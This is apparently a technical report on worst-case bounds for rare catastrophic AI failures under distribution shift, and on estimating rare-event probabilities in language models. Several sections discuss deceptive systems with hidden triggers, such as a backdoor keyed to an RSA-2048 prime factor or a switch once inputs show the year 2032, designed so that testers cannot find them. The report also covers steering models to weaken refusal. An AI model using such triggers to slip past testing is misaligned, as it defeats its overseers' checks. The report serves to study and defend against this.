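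Stability is more informative when costs vary by degree. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict whether people use healthcare. The models had almost the same accuracy on new data from 2015, but their performance diverged sharply in later years. On this problem and one about queues, they found that the designs with the highest stability kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts. Stability could distinguish between designs with similar average costs because it depends on the whole distribution of costs. When costs are only 0 or 1, two models with the same p have the same stability.

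The smallest KL shift also looks more natural for a graded cost. If the cost follows an exponential distribution, the smallest shift that doubles its mean stretches the distribution by a factor of two, as in the earlier example of longer project descriptions.

Stability is hard to estimate from samples when the threshold is high. For costs with roughly exponential tails and a mean of 1, the best possible estimator's error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size when the threshold is 2. When the threshold is 10, the error shrinks like one over the tenth root, so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. Sampling fails for a rare catastrophe because Namkoong and colleagues' estimator replaces P with the observed sample, and if that sample contains no catastrophes, the estimated stability is infinite. A developer has to get p some other way and put it into the formula.

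### One request or a million

So far, the radius has applied to a single request. KL divergence adds up over independent draws, so if n users' requests come independently from Q, the KL divergence of the whole log is n times that of one request. A radius of 1 nat for the whole log therefore allows only 1/n nat per request.

Suppose that p = 10⁻¹² and the assistant receives a million requests. Under P, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one in a million. With a radius of 1 nat per request, the worst-case probability of catastrophe is 4.3% for each request, which would mean about 43,000 catastrophes. If the radius is instead 1 nat for the entire log, the worst-case probability that the log contains at least one catastrophe is 9.5%.

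The second figure is lower because 1 nat for a million requests is a very strict limit. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, any test that uses the whole log to tell Q from P has false-positive and false-negative rates that add up to at least 0.18. The toy shift, at 0.058 nats per request, exceeds 1 nat after 18 requests and reaches 58,000 nats after a million. So the radius for the log has to grow with the number of requests, unless almost nothing changes after release.

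The likelihood-ratio ball is much easier to handle because if no request type becomes more than G times as common, the expected number of catastrophes is at most Gnp. This holds even if requests depend on one another, as long as the limit applies to each request given all the earlier ones. For a million requests with G = e, the chance of any catastrophe rises only from 1 in a million to 2.7 in a million.

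Another problem with a KL ball for the whole log is that it contains every distribution over logs close enough to P, including those under which the requests strongly depend on one another. *Robust Rare-Event Performance Analysis with Natural Non-Convex Constraints* (Blanchet, Dolan and Lam, 2014) shows how much this can inflate the worst case for a rare event.

In one example, each draw counts the heads in ten coin tosses, and the rare event is an average count above 8 over ten draws, or more than 80 heads in 100 tosses. Under the baseline model, the coin is fair and the event has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The real coin lands heads 55% of the time, so the true probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁸. The KL divergence between the two models is 0.05 nats per draw, or 0.5 nats for ten draws. But the worst-case probability over all distributions of ten-draw sequences within 0.5 nats of the baseline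 is 2.8%, more than 600,000 times the true probability.

In this worst case, about 97% of sequences come from a fair coin, and nearly all the rest are the rare sequences with more than 80 heads. No single biased coin produces this mixture. A coin biased enough to average 81 heads in 100 would need about 2 nats per draw, some forty times the limit.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-case and true probabilities widens as the sequence gets longer. The true probability falls exponentially with the number of draws, while the worst case is roughly the total radius divided by ln(1/p), where p is now the base probability of the whole event. They then require the draws to be independent and identically distributed, which makes the optimisation much harder because the quantity to maximise is no longer concave. They can solve it only approximately, for long sequences. They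 find how fast the worst-case probability shrinks with the number of draws by minimising Namkoong and colleagues' stability measure over the distributions allowed for a single draw. In both numerical examples, the resulting bound is much closer to the true probability.

Assuming independence lowers the worst case only slightly for the engineering assistant, because a catastrophe needs only one bad request, whereas getting more than 80 heads in 100 tosses requires many tosses to go the same way. In the example with a million requests and 1 nat for the log, the worst case falls only from 9.5% to 9.1%. The assumption would matter more for an event such as 1% of a day's answers being harmful. It may also be false, since a faulty program that sends the same request thousands of times makes the requests in a log highly dependent.

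### Is the KL worst case too pessimistic?

In their actuarial paper, Blanchet and colleagues call KL a safe and conservative choice for tail risks, but they also warn that the estimates may be very conservative when the radius is large relative to the rare event's probability.

One reason to think these worst-case values are too conservative is that the worst-case distribution puts its extra probability exactly on A. Suppose catastrophic inputs are scattered at random, so that each input belongs to A with probability p regardless of its content. Then the expected value of Q(A) is p for every Q, however far Q is from P. A shift can raise the probability of catastrophe only if there is some connection between the inputs it makes more common and the inputs that cause catastrophes.

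A developer who knows something about this connection can allow only some kinds of shift. *The s-value* (2021), by Gupta and Rothenhäusler, measures how sensitive a statistical estimate is to a change in the distribution of one chosen variable, while everything else keeps the same distribution given that variable. For the assistant, the variable could be the subject of the project. Suppose 1% of requests are about reactors, one reactor request in ten million is catastrophic, and no other requests are. Then p = 10⁻⁹. If only the mix of subjects can change, a KL radius of 1 lets reactor requests rise to 36% of the total, and the worst case is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 5.9% when any shift within that radius is allowed. But the developer has to believe that reactor requests after release will resemble those before it.

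A different divergence would also give a milder answer, but it might exclude shifts that matter. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, study which distributions of large losses each kind of ball contains. They conclude that KL is too permissive for some common models, such as the lognormal, because it produces the infinite worst-case averages that Hu and Hong warned about. Polynomial divergences, which include chi-squared, are too restrictive. Around a lognormal model, the heaviest tails they allow are those of other lognormals with slightly larger variance. Kruse and colleagues therefore design new divergences that fall between the two. They also prove that a small ball contains the same types of tail as a large one, because mixing a little of a distant distribution into P keeps the distant distribution's type of tail but greatly reduces the divergence.

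The best argument for taking the KL figure seriously is that mixtures like this do occur. Suppose that one new customer accounts for 5% of all requests, and that its software sends only requests in A. At p = 10⁻⁹, this shift has a KL divergence of 0.84 nats, which is within a radius of 1. The divergence is the same if the customer instead makes a single type of valve and sends only harmless requests about it, which also had a probability of 10⁻⁹ under P. Customers with such narrow needs are common. A chi-squared radius of 1.718 excludes both shifts, because each has a chi-squared divergence of 2.5 million. A developer who relies on the chi-squared figure is therefore assuming that no customer like the valve maker will appear.

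It therefore matters whether anything makes the new requests likely to fall in A. For the valve maker, that would take a coincidence. An attacker looks for A deliberately, trying different prompts until one works. Requests can also shift into A without an attacker, as with Hilton's imaginary model that changes its behaviour once its inputs show that the year is 2032. Suppose that such inputs have a probability of 10⁻⁹ under P. When 2032 arrives, nearly all requests will show the date, and the probability of catastrophe will be close to 1. That shift has a KL divergence of almost 20.7 nats, so it lies outside the KL ball of radius 1, and the ball's worst case of 5.9% is far too low.

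## Inputs to which the base distribution gives no probability

The shift to 2032 falls outside a KL ball of radius 1 nat. Inputs showing that year had a base probability of 10⁻⁹, so a developer could include the shift by raising the radius to 21 nats. If the base probability had been zero, no finite radius would have been large enough.

### Why a larger radius does not help

All three formulas give q = 0 when p = 0. The likelihood-ratio worst case, Gp, and the chi-squared worst case, p + √(c p(1 − p)), both equal 0 there. In the KL condition, for any fixed q above 0, q ln(q/p) grows without limit as p approaches 0, so only q = 0 satisfies the condition at p = 0.

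Aigner-Horev and colleagues require every distribution Q in a divergence ball to be absolutely continuous with respect to the base distribution P, so no Q in the ball gives probability to inputs to which P gives none. This condition is redundant for KL and chi-squared because, as Kuhn and colleagues show, both divergences are infinite whenever Q gives probability to something to which P gives none.

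In the toy case, P gives no probability to requests about satellites. Suppose two versions of the engineering assistant both fail on reactors, so that p = 0.01 for each. The first designs satellites safely, while the second answers every satellite request with a plan for a doomsday device. The two have the same worst case in every ball at every radius, for example 0.05 in the likelihood-ratio ball with G = 5. But if a fifth of requests after release are about satellites, the second assistant's catastrophe probability is at least 20%.

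The worst case over a KL ball falls very slowly as p shrinks, but it is zero when p = 0. A developer who uses a KL ball therefore has to know whether p is zero or just too small to measure, and they cannot find that out by sampling.

### A test for any φ-divergence

Other divergences treat new inputs differently. If satellites have a small base probability ε and Q gives them probability m, they contribute ε φ(m/ε) to the divergence. This equals m φ(t)/t, where t = m/ε. As ε shrinks to zero with m fixed, t grows without limit, so each unit of probability that Q gives to new inputs adds the limit of φ(t)/t to the divergence.

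For chi-squared, φ(t)/t is (t − 1)²/t, which grows like t. For KL it is ln t, which grows much more slowly but still has no upper limit. For the likelihood-ratio ball, φ(t) is infinite when t is above G. In all three cases, a shift that puts any probability on inputs to which the base distribution gives none has infinite divergence, so no ball of finite radius contains it. If φ(t)/t instead levels off at a finite number s, putting probability m on such inputs adds s times m to the divergence.

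Kuhn and colleagues tabulate this limit for the common divergences, including the Cressie–Read family, which is indexed by an order β. Order 2 gives chi-squared, up to a constant factor, and the divergence approaches KL as β approaches 1. The limit is infinite for every β above 1. For β between 0 and 1 it is 1/(1 − β), which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 100 at β = 0.99. KL is therefore on the border between the divergences that exclude new inputs and those that allow them.

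Bayraksan and Love (2015), who classified φ-divergences for problems with finitely many scenarios, say that a scenario can "pop" when it has no base probability but can receive some in the worst case. In an inventory problem, this might be a level of demand that the shop has never recorded. Each unit of probability moved to such scenarios adds the same amount to the divergence, whichever scenario receives it, so the worst case pops only those with the highest loss. In the toy case, satellites pop if the assistant handles them catastrophically, but not if it designs them safely, because moving probability to them would then not raise the average loss.

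### Total variation, Hellinger and reverse KL

Suppose that P(A) = 0 but A contains at least one possible input. The cheapest way to raise the probability of A to q is to put q on new inputs and multiply every other probability by 1 − q. The worst case is then the largest q for which

s q + φ(1 − q) ≤ radius.

Birghila and colleagues reach the same equation as a limit when p becomes very small. They print a minus sign before the second term, but the condition they start from gives a plus sign.

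The equation has simple solutions for several common divergences. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√Q − √P)² over all inputs. The last two rows of the table exchange P and Q in the usual divergences.

| Divergence | Limit of φ(t)/t | Worst case when p = 0 | At radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
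| Likelihood ratio, chi-squared, KL | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation, radius r | 1/2 | r | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger, radius h | 1 | h − h²/4 | 0.098 |
| Reverse KL, radius r | 1 | 1 − exp(−r) | 0.095 |
| Reverse chi-squared, radius c | 1 | c/(1 + c) | 0.091 |

A total variation ball is the easiest to interpret. Kuhn and colleagues connect it to Peter Huber's contamination model in statistics, in which a fraction r of the data can come from any distribution. If a new customer sends 5% of all requests, the shift has a total variation of at most 0.05, even if no one has sent such requests before. In the KL example, the valve maker's requests had a base probability of 10⁻⁹, which gave a divergence of 0.84 nats. If that probability had been zero, the KL divergence would have been infinite.

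Reverse KL fits a different problem, the error that comes from having only a finite sample. Suppose that P is the empirical distribution of N sampled requests, none of them catastrophic. A reverse KL ball of radius r around P contains the distributions under which the sample is at least exp(−rN) times as likely as it is under P. Setting exp(−rN) to 5% gives r ≈ 3/N, and the worst-case probability of catastrophe, 1 − exp(−r), is then also about 3/N. For a million requests this is about three in a million, which is the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of catastrophe after a million trials without one. A ball of this size makes no further allowance for users changing what they ask.

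Reverse KL also has the opposite limitation to KL, because it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an input that has positive probability under P. A reverse KL ball can therefore include a shift in which people start asking about satellites, but not one in which they stop asking about water pumps altogether.

The name "Hellinger" refers to two different measures. The Hellinger distance in the table, which Weber et al. used to certify models against changes in the data, allows new inputs. The Hellinger ball that Birghila and colleagues fitted to Danish fire claims excludes them because it limits the average of L raised to a power above 1.

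Many papers remove the difference between these divergences and KL by excluding any distribution that gives probability to inputs to which the base distribution gives none. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the standard ball from a restricted one with this added requirement, called absolute continuity, and note that most work on total variation uses the restricted ball. The worst-case probability over that ball jumps at p = 0. With a radius of 0.1, it is 0 when p = 0 but slightly above 0.1 when p = 10⁻³⁰⁰. A developer who takes a formula from this literature has to check which ball it applies to.

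The standard versions cover unforeseen inputs, but they assume that the model fails on all of them. For total variation, q is p + r, capped at 1. At r = 0.01, models with p = 10⁻⁹ and p = 10⁻³⁰ both have a worst case of about 1%, and so does a model with p = 0 that fails on a single string nobody has ever typed. Reducing p further therefore barely lowers the worst case. To get it below one in a million, the developer would have to argue that fewer than one request in a million will differ from what P describes, which is implausible for almost any product.

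### Distances between inputs

A Wasserstein ball takes account of how similar inputs are. Kuhn and colleagues describe P and Q as two piles of sand, where the divergence is the least effort needed to reshape one into the other, and each grain takes more effort the farther it moves. Moving sand to bare ground takes no more effort than moving it the same distance to ground that already has some, so distributions in the ball can give probability to inputs that have none under P. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use a known result that the worst case equals the base probability of an enlarged event, which contains every point within a certain distance of A. If P is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and A starts ten standard deviations out, p is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. With a radius of 0.1 under the distance they use, which averages squared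 movements, the worst case is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The worst case also depends on how the developer chooses to measure distance. Birghila and colleagues found that the worst-case tail of a heavy-tailed loss depends on the radius and the distance measure, and not on how heavy the tail of P is. For text, suppose that one 40-character sentence of eight words makes a model misbehave, and that the radius allows an average of one insertion per request. If an insertion is one character, up to 2.5% of requests can contain the sentence. If it is one word, up to 12.5% can, and if it is one sentence, every request can.

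### A missing string and a prime factor

Whether p is exactly zero often depends on how the developer represents P. If P is a log of a million requests, it gives zero probability to every string not in the log. Distributions in the three balls around P can only change how often each logged request occurs. If none of the requests is catastrophic, the worst case is 0 at any radius. If one is, p is 10⁻⁶ and the KL worst case at radius 1 is 9.5%. The Alignment Research Center makes the related point that in adversarial training, a tester who cannot find a catastrophic input also cannot write down a finite list of inputs with a positive catastrophe probability.

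A language model used as P, by contrast, gives every string it can represent some probability, however small. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its last step, the softmax, turns a score for each possible token into a probability by exponentiating it, which never gives zero. This holds only if the developer samples from all the tokens. Many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step to avoid nonsense, which gives most strings a probability of exactly zero.

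A hidden trigger is a feature, absent from ordinary inputs, that switches a model to bad behaviour. It can be far harder to guess than any sentence. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when its input contains one of the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. Each prime has 309 digits, and nobody has published either of them. The model can check a candidate with a single division, but testers would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce one of the primes.

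If P is a language model that guesses each digit at random, p is near 10⁻³⁰⁹. With the matched radii, the three worst cases are:

- 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰⁹ for the likelihood-ratio ball
- 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵ for the chi-squared ball
- 0.0014 for the KL ball

At a billion requests a day, the KL figure would mean 1.4 million catastrophes a day, while the other two would mean that none ever happens.

The KL figure stops looking absurd once someone factors the number. Suppose that person then sends one request containing a factor among a billion ordinary ones. This shift has a KL divergence of only 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats, so even a very small KL ball contains it. Its chi-squared divergence is 10²⁹¹, and its largest likelihood ratio is 10³⁰⁰. No developer would choose radii that large, so in practice the chi-squared and likelihood-ratio balls exclude this shift, just as they would if the trigger's base probability were zero.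 If the catastrophe must never happen, that one request may matter more than all the others.

A KL ball of radius 1 still excludes larger shifts. The divergence is about 7 nats if 1% of requests contain a factor, and 711 nats if all of them do.

Rounding can also turn a tiny probability into zero. A program that stores p in double precision rounds 10⁻³³⁰ to 0, which changes the KL worst case from 0.0013 to 0. Storing ln p instead avoids this.

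### How the choice of smoothing sets the answer

A developer can avoid zeros by smoothing P, which means moving a little probability to strings that don't appear in the data. The following table applies this to the 40-character trigger sentence. The assumptions are that the sentence does not appear in the log, that a language model trained on the log gives it a probability of 10⁻¹², and that a red team's procedure for writing prompts gives it 10⁻⁶. In the table, random text means 40 characters, each drawn from 100 symbols.

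| Base distribution | p | Chi-squared, c = 1.718 | KL, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a million requests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log mixed with 1% random text | 10⁻⁸² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0055 |
| Language model trained on the log | 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.043 |
| Red team's procedure | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.095 |

The developer cannot tell from the log which of these distributions to use, because the log contains no instance of the sentence. The worst case therefore depends on the developer's decision about unseen strings, even though the model and the radius are the same in every row.

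For KL, the amount of smoothing matters much less than the kind. Reducing the share of random text from 1% to one in a billion lowers the KL worst case only from 0.0055 to 0.0050, but lowers the chi-squared worst case by a factor of about 3,000. Adding the 1% of random text also barely changes how far ordinary shifts are from P, raising their KL divergence by at most 0.01 nats. A developer who uses KL can therefore reasonably add a little noise, but still has to choose what kind.

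For the RSA trigger, even the kind of noise makes little difference to the KL figure, as long as nobody knows the factors. Guessing among 100 characters instead of ten digits lowers p to about 10⁻⁶¹⁸ and halves the KL figure to 0.0007. Drawing random primes of the right size raises p to about 10⁻³⁰⁵ but leaves the KL figure at 0.0014.

Some wider distributions still give zero probability to all real inputs. One of ARC's estimation methods represents inputs as vectors and replaces them with a multivariate normal distribution. Developers would choose its mean and covariance to make the estimated catastrophe probability as high as possible, then train the model to lower it. But actual text corresponds to a finite set of vectors, and a normal distribution spread over the whole space gives any finite set zero probability. At any finite radius, none of the three balls around it contains any distribution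 over actual text. The method may still be useful for training, where P need not resemble real use, but developers would learn nothing about real requests from a worst case around that P.

### Inputs that only the system can foresee

ARC concedes that widening P will not catch every deceptive system. In its example, a system knows that it will meet a particular input x, which offers a good opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If the testers do not know about x or cannot produce it, they cannot tell what the system will do on x. ARC suggests in a footnote that x could contain the answer to a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects someone to solve. The RSA trigger is a concrete version of this. The footnote's other example is a prediction about the future that the system derives from "arcane sociological principles".

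ARC's simplest response is to add noise. With uniform noise over all inputs, P gives catastrophic inputs some probability if any exist. But those catastrophic inputs may not be the ones that matter in practice, and the formulas make this problem worse because q depends only on the total probability of A.

Suppose that failures on meaningless strings have probability 10⁻⁶ under the noise, and that the model also has the RSA trigger. The KL worst case is 9.5%, almost entirely because of the meaningless strings. If the developers train those failures away, the worst case falls to 0.14%, although the model's response to the factor has not changed.

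ARC's second suggestion is to use the red team's procedure as P. The procedure might use other AI systems to modify ordinary requests or to write catastrophic ones from scratch. This could work well when the trigger is a future event that the system has predicted, because a red team can invent many futures, and one might resemble the prediction closely enough to trigger the catastrophe. If an input drawn from P does so with probability 10⁻²⁰, the KL worst case at radius 1 is 2.4%. But the red team can only guess at a prime factor, so for the RSA trigger this suggestion works no better than using random digits.

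A tiny p also undermines ARC's comparison between benign and deceptive systems. ARC warns that the catastrophe detector may flag harmless actions. If these false alarms are more common than the deceptive system's catastrophic actions, the estimate cannot distinguish the two systems. The RSA trigger adds only 10⁻³⁰⁹ to the probability, so a false alarm rate of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would hide it. Both systems would also have nearly the same worst case in every ball.

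The developers may not know whether a trigger exists. ARC considers a function that is equally likely to be 0 on every input or 1 on exactly one of N inputs, where no feasible computation can reveal which case holds. ARC considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1. With N = 10³⁰⁹, this estimate is 5 × 10⁻³¹⁰, and the KL formula gives a worst-case probability of 0.0014.

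That is almost the same worst case as if the trigger certainly existed. If it does not exist, the true worst case is 0, so the average over the two possibilities is only 0.0007. The mismatch grows as the developers become more confident that there is no trigger. If they give the trigger a 1% chance of existing, the average worst case is 0.000014, but their estimate of p is 10⁻³¹¹, for which the KL formula still gives 0.0014. In the likelihood-ratio ball, lowering the chance to 1% lowers the worst case to 1% of its value. A developer who is unsure whether a trigger exists should therefore compute the KL worst case for each possibility and then average, because their doubt barely changes the result if they put an averaged p into the formula.

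Estimates can also go wrong when a system looks for several signs of the same event. To avoid being fooled, a deceptive system might run ten separate checks that someone has really factored RSA-2048. All ten pass when the input contains the true factor, so p remains near 10⁻³⁰⁹. An estimator that treats the checks as independent, each with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁹, would multiply them and get 10⁻³⁰⁹⁰. The KL formula reduces this error to a factor of ten, giving 0.00014 instead of 0.0014, but the other two balls do not reduce it in this way.

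ARC mainly hopes to handle inputs that testers cannot produce by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. The estimate should include any information the system has that it will meet a catastrophic input. Testers do not need to have the factor for this. Suppose that the system assigns a 30% probability to someone publishing the factors, after which one request in a thousand would contain one. If the developers could read this forecast and include it in P, p would rise from 10⁻³⁰⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The worst cases would then be 0.0008 for the likelihood-ratio ball, 0.023 for chi-squared and 0.18 for KL.

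In that situation the ball adds little, because a base probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is alarming enough to stop a release. Getting the forecast out of the system is the hard part. ARC relates this to eliciting latent knowledge, its name for the problem of extracting information that a model has learned but may not report honestly.

ARC is optimistic because training used a finite amount of compute to produce the system, including any information it contains about future inputs. A parallel process using similar compute might therefore build up an estimate that uses the same information. It would start by treating the network as random and then add, step by step, what training had put into it. ARC illustrates the starting point with a system that acts catastrophically when its input satisfies a logical formula. A random input satisfies each clause of the formula with probability 7/8, so multiplying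 the probabilities for 4,000 clauses gives about 10⁻²³².

This estimate is sensible if someone chose the formula at random, but very bad if training selected a formula that future inputs will satisfy, because the true probability in use could then be close to 1. The KL worst case for 10⁻²³² at radius 1 is only 0.0019, so the ball does not make up for not knowing how training chose the formula.

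## Experiments that estimate the base probability, and what their errors do to the worst case

All three worst-case formulas need the base probability p as an input. We can calculate p for a guessed prime factor, but researchers have to estimate it for the failures of a trained network. The best evidence on how well they can do this comes from Wu and Hilton, who tested estimation methods on language models small enough to check the answers by brute force.

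### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model ranking a chosen target token highest as the next token, and they asked how often a random input causes this. The models always output their top-ranked token, so each input either always produces the target or never does.

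The experiments used eight base distributions, each of which chooses the tokens of a short input (21 to 34 tokens) independently. For example, one produces strings of hexadecimal digits, one produces English words in random order, and one fills the gaps in a fixed pattern of letters and words. The experiments ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then tested the methods on up to 256 random target tokens whose true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times per estimate, which is too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

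Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common, then weight each hit by its probability under P divided by its probability under that distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token frequencies at each position separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

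The walk in MHIS converges to a distribution proportional to P × exp(score/T), where the score is the target's and T is a constant. This is the same exponential tilting that produces the worst case in a KL ball, with the target's score in place of the indicator of A. MHIS therefore samples from the distribution with the highest average score among all those whose KL divergence from P is no larger than its own.

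The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, estimate the probability without looking for an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the network's final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each set into a part along one well-chosen direction and a remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder to make 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and counts how many would produce the target. This works only to the extent that the two parts are independent. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline that fits a roughly bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

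The Itakura–Saito loss for an estimate p̂ of the true probability p is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a three-parameter curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The last column below converts their results for squared error in ln p̂ into a typical factor by which the estimate is too high or too low.

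| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

Importance sampling did best on average for every model. MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling, so its main problem is the independence assumption. Even the best method's error varied a lot between base distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS's typical error ranged from 3-fold for the fixed pattern of letters and words to 11-fold for strings of programming names.

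These results come from an easy version of the problem. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single bad token could filter it out, whereas real catastrophes would probably involve long outputs or actions in the world. The base distributions are also very narrow. The hexadecimal one gives zero probability to any ordinary English request, so no worst case computed from it would cover one.

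### The same benchmark without the correction

A developer could not make Wu and Hilton's adjustment in practice, because it requires the true probabilities of similar events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) rescored the benchmark without it. The paper's loss stays finite when an estimate is zero, and a parameter α sets how much more heavily the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both about equally, and at α = 2 it is close to the Itakura–Saito loss.

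They also added a method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, moves each copy at random within a fitted distribution of activations, and repeats until the population produces the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

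Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods ranked worst instead of best, because they often found no input that produced the rarest targets and so returned an estimate of exactly zero. On the four-layer model with α = 1.5, the average loss was 28 for GA-AMLS, 47 for QLD, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. With α = 2, it was 857 for QLD and 4,547 for GA-AMLS. QLD tends to overestimate, which helps it when underestimates are penalized heavily. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on which errors are worse.

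The size of the errors matters more here than the ranking. Across target tokens, the standard deviation of the error in log₁₀ p̂ was 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS, depending on the model and the base distribution. A standard deviation of 3.1 means thousandfold errors are common. Repeated runs gave nearly the same estimate, so a developer could not detect such an error by rerunning the method.

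Much of the error seems to come from the method's assumptions about extreme activations. In a small test on the hexadecimal distribution, GA-AMLS's estimates were at least a thousandfold too low on 8% of targets when it used its default heavy-tailed distribution of activations, and on 92% when it used a normal distribution. The method can also count activations that no real input would produce.

Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain at the bottom of the range. At p = 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

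### Carrying the errors through the formulas

If a developer's estimate of p is ten times too high or too low, the resulting errors in the three worst cases differ greatly. Suppose the true value of p is 10⁻⁹ and the radii are the matched ones (G = e, c = 1.718 and r = 1 nat).

| Estimate of p | Likelihood ratio | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (ten times too high) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.068 |
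| 10⁻⁹ (correct) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.059 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ (ten times too low) | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.052 |

A tenfold error in p puts the likelihood-ratio result off by a factor of ten, the chi-squared result by the square root of ten, about 3.2, and the KL result by 11% to 15%. For small errors, the percentage error in the KL result q is the percentage error in p divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the worst-case shift multiplies the odds of A. Here that factor is about 60 million, so a 1% error in p changes q by 0.06%.

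The typical 5-fold error of MHIS would therefore make the chi-squared worst case wrong by a factor of 2.3, and the KL worst case wrong by about 13% for a probability near 10⁻⁷. Guessing the same probability for every token would make the KL worst case wrong by only about 21%. Across the benchmark's four orders of magnitude in p, the KL worst case falls only from 0.12 at the highest p to 0.059 at the lowest. A developer who has settled on a KL ball of radius 1 would therefore gain little from better estimators.

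Such a developer should worry more about errors in the radius r than about errors in p. At p = 10⁻⁹, a 1% error in r changes the KL worst case by 0.94%, about 17 times as much as a 1% error in p does. In the other two balls, errors in p and in the radius matter about equally.

The KL worst case is fairly insensitive to errors in the estimate of p, unless the estimate is zero. If the true p is 10⁻⁹ and an estimator returns 10⁻¹², the KL worst case falls from 0.059 to 0.043. If the estimator returns 0, all three formulas give a worst case of 0, so zeros are the most dangerous errors importance sampling makes. A developer who gets a zero should replace it with an upper limit on p.

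An estimator that is correct on average for p can also give values of q that are far too low on average. Suppose the true p is 10⁻⁹, and an estimator returns zero nine times out of ten and 10⁻⁸ the tenth time. Its average is correct, and so is the average likelihood-ratio worst case, because Gp is proportional to p. But the average chi-squared worst case is only 32% of the correct value, and the average KL worst case is only 11%. Importance sampling is unbiased in theory, but it fails in roughly this way, returning many zeros and a few large values. A developer should therefore average the estimates of p before applying the formula.

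### Probabilities over outputs for a fixed query

Several recent papers on rare behaviour in larger models estimate g(x), the chance that the model answers one fixed query harmfully, rather than p.

Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

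One method samples from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. The method then reweights the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. It matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method from physical simulation that doesn't need an unsafe version. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn out harmful. It then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some in the crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen,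 but poorly chosen groups make it noisy.

In one test, a 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. One of the best versions of the method, with 14,336 samples per run, averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. The direct estimate rests on only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is 28%, too large to confirm that the method is as accurate as this close match suggests. The estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability itself. By Liu and colleagues' measure, this version did as well as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many samples, and a version that grouped stories only by their toxicity so far was worse than direct sampling.

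On Llama-3.1-8B they estimated the probability of more common events. For a request about illegal goods, direct sampling gave an estimate of 0.25%, and their method gave 0.31% using about a tenth as many samples.

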